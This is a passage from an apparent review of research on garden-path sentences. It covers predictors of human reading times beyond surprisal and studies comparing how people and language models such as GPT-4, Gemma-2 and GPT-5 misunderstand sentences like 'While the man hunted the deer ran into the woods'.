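Few researchers have tried any of these measures on garden paths. The broadest comparison is a conference abstract by Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth, in *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*. They tested five alternatives to surprisal on the SAP data:

- **Lossy-context surprisal**, after deleting 20%, 50% or 80% of the context.
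- **Attention entropy** from GPT-2.
- **Retrieval interference**, from an established memory model in which words with similar grammatical features compete.
- **Integration cost**, which grows with the distance between a word and the earlier words it depends on.
- **Similarity interference**, based on how alike the words' vectors are in BERT, another transformer.

Vrazitulis and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each measure to reading times on the spillover words. This was a generous test, because the regression estimated each measure's effect from the same slowdowns it had to explain. Even so, none of the five other measures systematically beat surprisal across seven contrasts, which covered garden paths, attachment ambiguities and agreement errors. Where surprisal predicted too little slowing, as in MV/RR sentences, the others tended to do even worse. Higher values of retrieval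 interference and integration cost also went with faster reading, the opposite of the expected effect.

The last three measures were supplemented by a count of how many links in the sentence's dependency tree changed when the disambiguating word arrived. This count is closer to a repair theory than Zhou and colleagues' belief update is, because it depends on how different the two parses are. Adding it still didn't produce large enough effects. However, the count came from an ordinary parser, which may not adopt the wrong parse where people do, and would then have no wrong links to change.

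According to their abstract, Vrazitulis and colleagues tested each measure in place of surprisal. Studies of ordinary text add attention entropy to surprisal and test whether the two together predict reading better than surprisal alone. Attention entropy could still improve predictions for garden-path sentences when combined with surprisal.

In eye-movement data, too, Timkey and colleagues found that lossy-context surprisal predicted rereading no better than surprisal from models with intact memories.

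Inner-layer surprisal has had some success in predicting the difficulty of garden-path sentences. *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers better capture the difficulty of challenging constructions, while earlier layers do better on ordinary text. As Riccio and Maturo describe the study, the change in probabilities between the first and last layers also improved the fit to self-paced reading of garden-path sentences. The layer that works best for ordinary text is therefore probably not the best one for garden paths.

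A measure can fit reading times better and still predict too small a slowdown. The simplest version of this measure, the change in a word's surprisal between the first and last layers, gives the same size difference between two sentences as final surprisal does if the word's first-layer surprisal is the same in both. Suppose the first layer gives *remained* 9 bits in both sentences because it tracks only word pairs, while the last layer gives it 7.6 bits in the ambiguous sentence and 3.3 in the control. The changes between layers are then 1.4 and 5.7 bits, which differ by 4.3 bits, the same as the gap in final surprisal. Measures that compare the full sets of next-word probabilities at the two layers could do better, since they don't reduce to this subtraction.

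Timkey and colleagues doubt that inner layers would close the gap for rereading. They did not test this, but they expect early layers to fit forward reading even better than the final layer does, and late layers to behave much like the final one.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports the most positive result on the SAP data. Barenholtz treats GPT-2's states for successive words as points on a path. He fits a straight line through the states for the previous three words, extends it by one word to get a predicted point, and measures how far the actual state is from the predicted point. On the Natural Stories corpus, this extrapolation error was almost unrelated to surprisal (a correlation of 0.04) and predicted reading times independently of it.

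At the disambiguating word, the error was substantially higher in ambiguous sentences than in controls. Adding it to a regression on 95,173 reading times from the SAP garden paths improved the fit (p = 0.0004), while adding surprisal did not (p = 0.71). The regression also included the time spent on the previous word, which makes the advantage for internal states less clear. On the spillover words, that time already includes much of the garden-path slowdown, which may have left little for surprisal to explain.

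The effect is also very small. An increase of one standard deviation in extrapolation error lengthened reading time by about 0.5%, or 2 milliseconds on a word that takes 400. At that rate, the error would have to rise by about 81 standard deviations to slow a reader from 400 milliseconds to 600. Barenholtz concentrates on a three-word line at the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers. A five-word line at that layer did not significantly improve the fit, but a five-word line at the top layer improved it considerably more than the three-word line did. Even if the effect at the top layer is twice as large, as the improvement in fit roughly suggests, the same slowdown would require a rise of about 40 standard deviations.

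Barenholtz estimated these effects from the garden-path sentences, using a regression that allowed for differences between readers but not between the 24 sets of sentences. With so few sets, a handful of unusual sentences could produce an effect this small. A stronger test would use the filler sentences to estimate how much extrapolation error slows reading, then use that estimate to predict reading times on the garden-path sentences, as van Schijndel and Linzen did for surprisal.

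## Do models misunderstand garden-path sentences as people do?

Reading times show how hard a word is to process, but not what the reader ends up believing. Someone can pause for half a second at *ran* in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and still believe afterward that the man hunted the deer. Surprisal theory has trouble explaining this, because a word that clashes with a parse should nearly eliminate that parse. Repair theories can explain it more easily, because readers can leave a repair unfinished. Comprehension questions test the reader's final interpretation, and language models can answer them too.

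### Readers who keep the wrong meaning

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, gave students 42 such sentences mixed with 92 fillers. After each sentence, the students answered a question such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" and rated their confidence. The researchers counted "no" as correct, because the sentence doesn't say what Bill hunted. In the control, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", *hunted* already has an object.

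The table shows how often 36 students answered "yes" after reading each sentence at their own pace. In the long versions, *the deer* became *the deer that was brown and graceful*.

| Sentence | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path, the deer "ran into the woods" | 28.6% | 43.7% |
| Garden path, the deer "paced in the zoo" | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| Control with *the pheasant* | 10.7% | 16.3% |

The students kept the wrong meaning more often when it was plausible, and when a longer phrase gave them more time to commit to the wrong parse. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Another 36 students saw the words one at a time at a fixed pace and made more mistakes, answering "yes" for 44% of the short, plausible garden paths.

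These readers had not simply given up on the sentence. In a second experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". They correctly said "yes" 88% of the time when asked whether the steak fell to the floor. They also said "yes" 62% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed the steak. Nobody answered both questions about the same sentence, but with rates this high, at least half of the readings (62 + 88 − 100 = 50%) would have led to "yes" on both.

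Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation. On this account, readers make *the steak* the subject of *fell* because the verb needs one, but they don't go on to remove it as the object of *chewed*. Slattery and colleagues instead attribute the error to two structures that compete in the reader's mind.

### How many wrong answers are reasonable inferences?

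If a man is hunting and the sentence mentions a deer, readers can reasonably guess that he is hunting the deer. Such inferences are common, and Paape and colleagues' processing tree has a branch for them. Christianson and colleagues removed the garden path by reversing the clauses ("…steak fell to the floor as Harry chewed"), but readers still answered "yes" 49% of the time when asked, for example, whether Harry had chewed the steak.

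They avoided this problem by using verbs such as *dress* and *bathe*, which describe something people do to themselves when there is no object. "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" means that Anna dressed herself, so a reader who has parsed it correctly has no reason to infer that she dressed the baby. Sixteen students read these sentences and versions with the clauses in the other order, and another 16 read them and versions with a comma after the verb.

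| Verb | Control | "Yes" after garden path | "Yes" after control | Estimated share keeping the wrong parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dress* type | Other order | 65.6% | 12.5% | 61% |
| *hunt* type | Other order | 75.0% | 49.0% | 51% |
| *dress* type | Comma | 57.3% | 11.5% | 52% |
| *hunt* type | Comma | 71.9% | 41.7% | 52% |

The last column is a rough calculation from their figures. Suppose that a share m of readers keep the wrong parse and always say "yes", while the rest answer as they would after the control. Then

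correct after garden path = (1 − m) × correct after control

For *hunt* verbs with the comma control, m = 1 − 0.281 / 0.583, or 52%.

The estimated share of lingering misreadings is the same for *dress* and *hunt* verbs, although the raw garden-path effect is much larger for *dress* verbs (46 points with the comma control) than for *hunt* verbs (30 points). The raw effect is smaller for *hunt* verbs because many readers would have said "yes" anyway. Inference therefore explains many of the wrong answers, but not the difference between garden paths and controls. The figure of about half may not be typical, because the groups were small and the sentences all had long ambiguous phrases.

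### Giving people and models the same questions

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked such questions of people and 32 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, along with training checkpoints of two OLMo models. They used 45 sets of sentences with *hunt* verbs and 24 with verbs such as *wash* and *drop*, which need no object. In half of the *hunt* sentences, they made the wrong reading implausible, for example by replacing *the deer* with *the child*. For the controls, they reversed the order of the clauses.

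Each person read only one test sentence, so nobody could get used to the construction. The words appeared one every half second, and the person then had five seconds to answer a question. Ten people answered each of the 456 questions. People were right 95% of the time on simple questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but 37% of the time on questions about the wrong reading.

The table shows accuracy on the harder questions, first for the garden-path sentences and then for the controls. For models, accuracy is the average probability of the correct answer over eight versions of the prompt.

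| | *hunted the deer* | *hunted the child* | *washed the dog* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% / 20% | 48% / 56% | 30% / 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% / 22% | 36% / 55% | 20% / 46% |
| GPT-4 | 9% / 16% | 62% / 83% | 22% / 83% |
| o1-preview | 68% / 44% | 89% / 92% | 92% / 99% |

Gemma-2-9B performs very much like people. Both do worst when the wrong reading is plausible, and both lose the most from the garden path with *wash* verbs. For those verbs, the earlier calculation again gives a loss of 52% for people, although the experiment was quite different. The loss is 56% for Gemma-2-9B, 73% for GPT-4 and only 8% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

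The *hunted the deer* column is a poor measure of garden-path difficulty. People said "yes" (or ran out of time) about 80% of the time even in the control, and the garden path added only 7 percentage points, an effect that was not quite statistically significant. Amouyal and colleagues note that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". In o1-preview, the effect is reversed. The model may have recognised this type of sentence, since 24 of the 45 sets came from the 2001 study and such examples are well known.

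All the models ranked the six conditions by difficulty much as people did. Within each family, the larger models also came closer to people's ranking of individual sentences. This second comparison is more demanding, because a model could put the six averages in roughly the right order using only the fact that men hunt deer more often than children.

### Paraphrases and drawings

Asking a model to paraphrase avoids some of the trouble with yes-or-no questions. The models had to split each sentence in two, and the right answer for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models got over 90% of the controls right, and every model did worse on the garden-path sentences.

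Models that answer "yes" after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" seldom write that the man hunted the deer. This suggests that their answers to the control questions are mostly inferences, and that the garden path also causes a grammatical error. However, the control is easy to split into clauses because *while* marks the boundary. In the garden-path sentence, a model has to work out where the first clause ends.

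Sentence difficulty was only moderately consistent across the two tasks. When a sentence that a model paraphrased correctly was compared with one that it didn't, the model had given the correct answer a higher probability for the correctly paraphrased sentence about 70% of the time, on average.

The researchers also had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the sentences and sorted the pictures by hand. For *wash* verbs, 75% of the garden-path pictures showed the wrong reading (the boy washing a barking dog), compared with 21% for the controls. For plausible *hunt* sentences, the figures were 80% and 76%. This is unsurprising, because it is hard to draw a hunter and a running deer without seeming to show the hunter chasing the deer.

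### Are garden paths harder for models than other sentences?

A second study, *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2026), tested 31 models on seven structures. Four are garden paths, including one in which a word looks like a noun but is a verb, such as "houses" in "The complex houses married soldiers", which means that a complex provides the soldiers with housing. The other three strain memory or logic.

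OpenAI's reasoning models can't answer without reasoning, so the researchers compared low and high effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the low-effort score plus the reported gain from high effort.

| Structure | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, control | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z: "While the man hunted the deer ran…" | 13 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
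| NP/S: "The policeman saw the lights were off" | 30 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| Noun or verb: "The complex houses married soldiers" | 19 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| MV/RR: "The chef hired last month worked overtime" | 42 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| Nested: "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" | 32 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| Negatives: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | 28 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| Similar nouns: "The banker that the barber praised climbed…" | 37 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

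At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 47% on the garden paths and 94% on the other structures, while people found the two groups about equally hard. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require discarding a wrong interpretation. They haven't tested this explanation.

The contrast is much smaller after accounting for the controls. GPT-5 averaged only about 65% on the controls for the four garden paths, compared with 96% on the controls for the other three, so about two thirds of the 47-point gap is there even without any garden path. This is probably because of the questions. After "The policeman saw that the lights were off", it is reasonable to say that the policeman saw the lights, but the researchers count "yes" as wrong. Garden-path effects remain for *the complex houses* (45% on the garden-path sentences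 against 80% on the controls) and MV/RR (65% against 98%).

People's scores also show that slower reading doesn't always go with more misunderstanding. In the SAP data, MV/RR sentences slowed readers most. In this study, people understood MV/RR sentences better than any other garden path and did worst on NP/Z. The comparison is loose because the sentences were different and the NP/Z questions invite inferences. Still, it is a reason not to treat reading time and comprehension as measures of the same difficulty.

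### Stronger models and more reasoning

Larger models did not consistently do better on garden-path sentences. In the Llama family, the 11-billion-parameter model averaged 60% and the 90-billion-parameter model averaged 33%. Some low scores, though, are a sign of greater ability. The smallest Qwen model averaged 45%, close to chance, while one over twenty times larger averaged 20%, which requires a consistent preference for the wrong answer.

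Larger models did generally rank the seven structures by difficulty more as people do, and o4-mini matched people best, with a correlation of 0.93. The human pattern of doing worse on hard sentences than on controls appeared mainly in models of middling strength, because the weakest models did equally badly on both and the strongest did equally well. The gap appeared or closed at different levels of model strength for different structures.

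Reasoning helped the stronger models and often hurt the weak ones. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's average on the garden-path sentences from 47% to about 89%. The largest Qwen model gained 44 points on NP/S but nothing on NP/Z, and the smallest lost at least 28 points on every garden-path type. These figures are rougher than the others because the researchers ran each prompt only once with full reasoning.

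Extra reasoning probably fixes different mistakes in different sentences. In NP/Z, GPT-5 did no better on the control than on the garden path at either level of effort, so extra reasoning may only have helped it detect that the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted. In MV/RR, where its accuracy on the controls was already 98%, the rise from 65% to 94% on the garden paths looks more like recovery from a wrong parse. A model that writes out its reasoning can repeat the sentence's words and compute new internal states for them, which it can't do in a single pass.

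Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so 47% is not an estimate of how models of late 2026 perform. Even GPT-5 did far better than that when it reasoned for longer.

### Do the same mistakes have the same cause?

A model and a person can give the same wrong answer under very different conditions. Amouyal and colleagues' participants saw each word briefly and couldn't go back, while the models had access to the whole sentence and the question, so fading memory could explain a person's error but not a model's.

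A model can also misunderstand a sentence without assigning high surprisal to any word in it. It computes the surprisal of *ran* before it reaches the question. If it still gives the correct parse some probability at that point, surprisal stays modest, but the way it processes the question can still lead it to answer that the man hunted the deer. Hanna and Mueller's results suggest roughly this, since the features behind a model's next-word predictions had little to do with its answers.

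In the 2025 study, Amouyal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how often people misunderstood a sentence and the surprisal of its disambiguating word under Gemma-2-9B. The human scores are noisy because each sentence had only ten answers, so the study could have missed a weak relation, but it shows no sign of a strong one.

A model's wrong answers also do not match the traces that an abandoned parse leaves in its later predictions. Ding found that models answer "yes" much more often after a garden path than after the version with a comma, and more often still when the ambiguous phrase is long, as people do. But in the ten models that could answer the control questions, sentences with more wrong answers did not leave a stronger trace. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, and both measures were reliable enough to show a clear relation if there were one. If one sign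 of the wrong parse can increase without the other in the same model, similar error rates in people and models are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Better evidence comes from changing the conditions and seeing whether models' errors change as people's do. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini a second task to do at the same time. Their accuracy then depended more on whether a sentence was plausible ("The cocktail was blended by the bartender") or not ("The bartender was blended by the cocktail"). This resembles good-enough interpretation, in which a reader who can't spend much effort on a sentence chooses the meaning that makes sense. The example sentences are passives, though, with no wrong parse to abandon. Running the same test on the *dress* sentences would show whether a second task also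 makes models worse at giving up a parse, because a plausible guess can't be mistaken for a misreading in those sentences.
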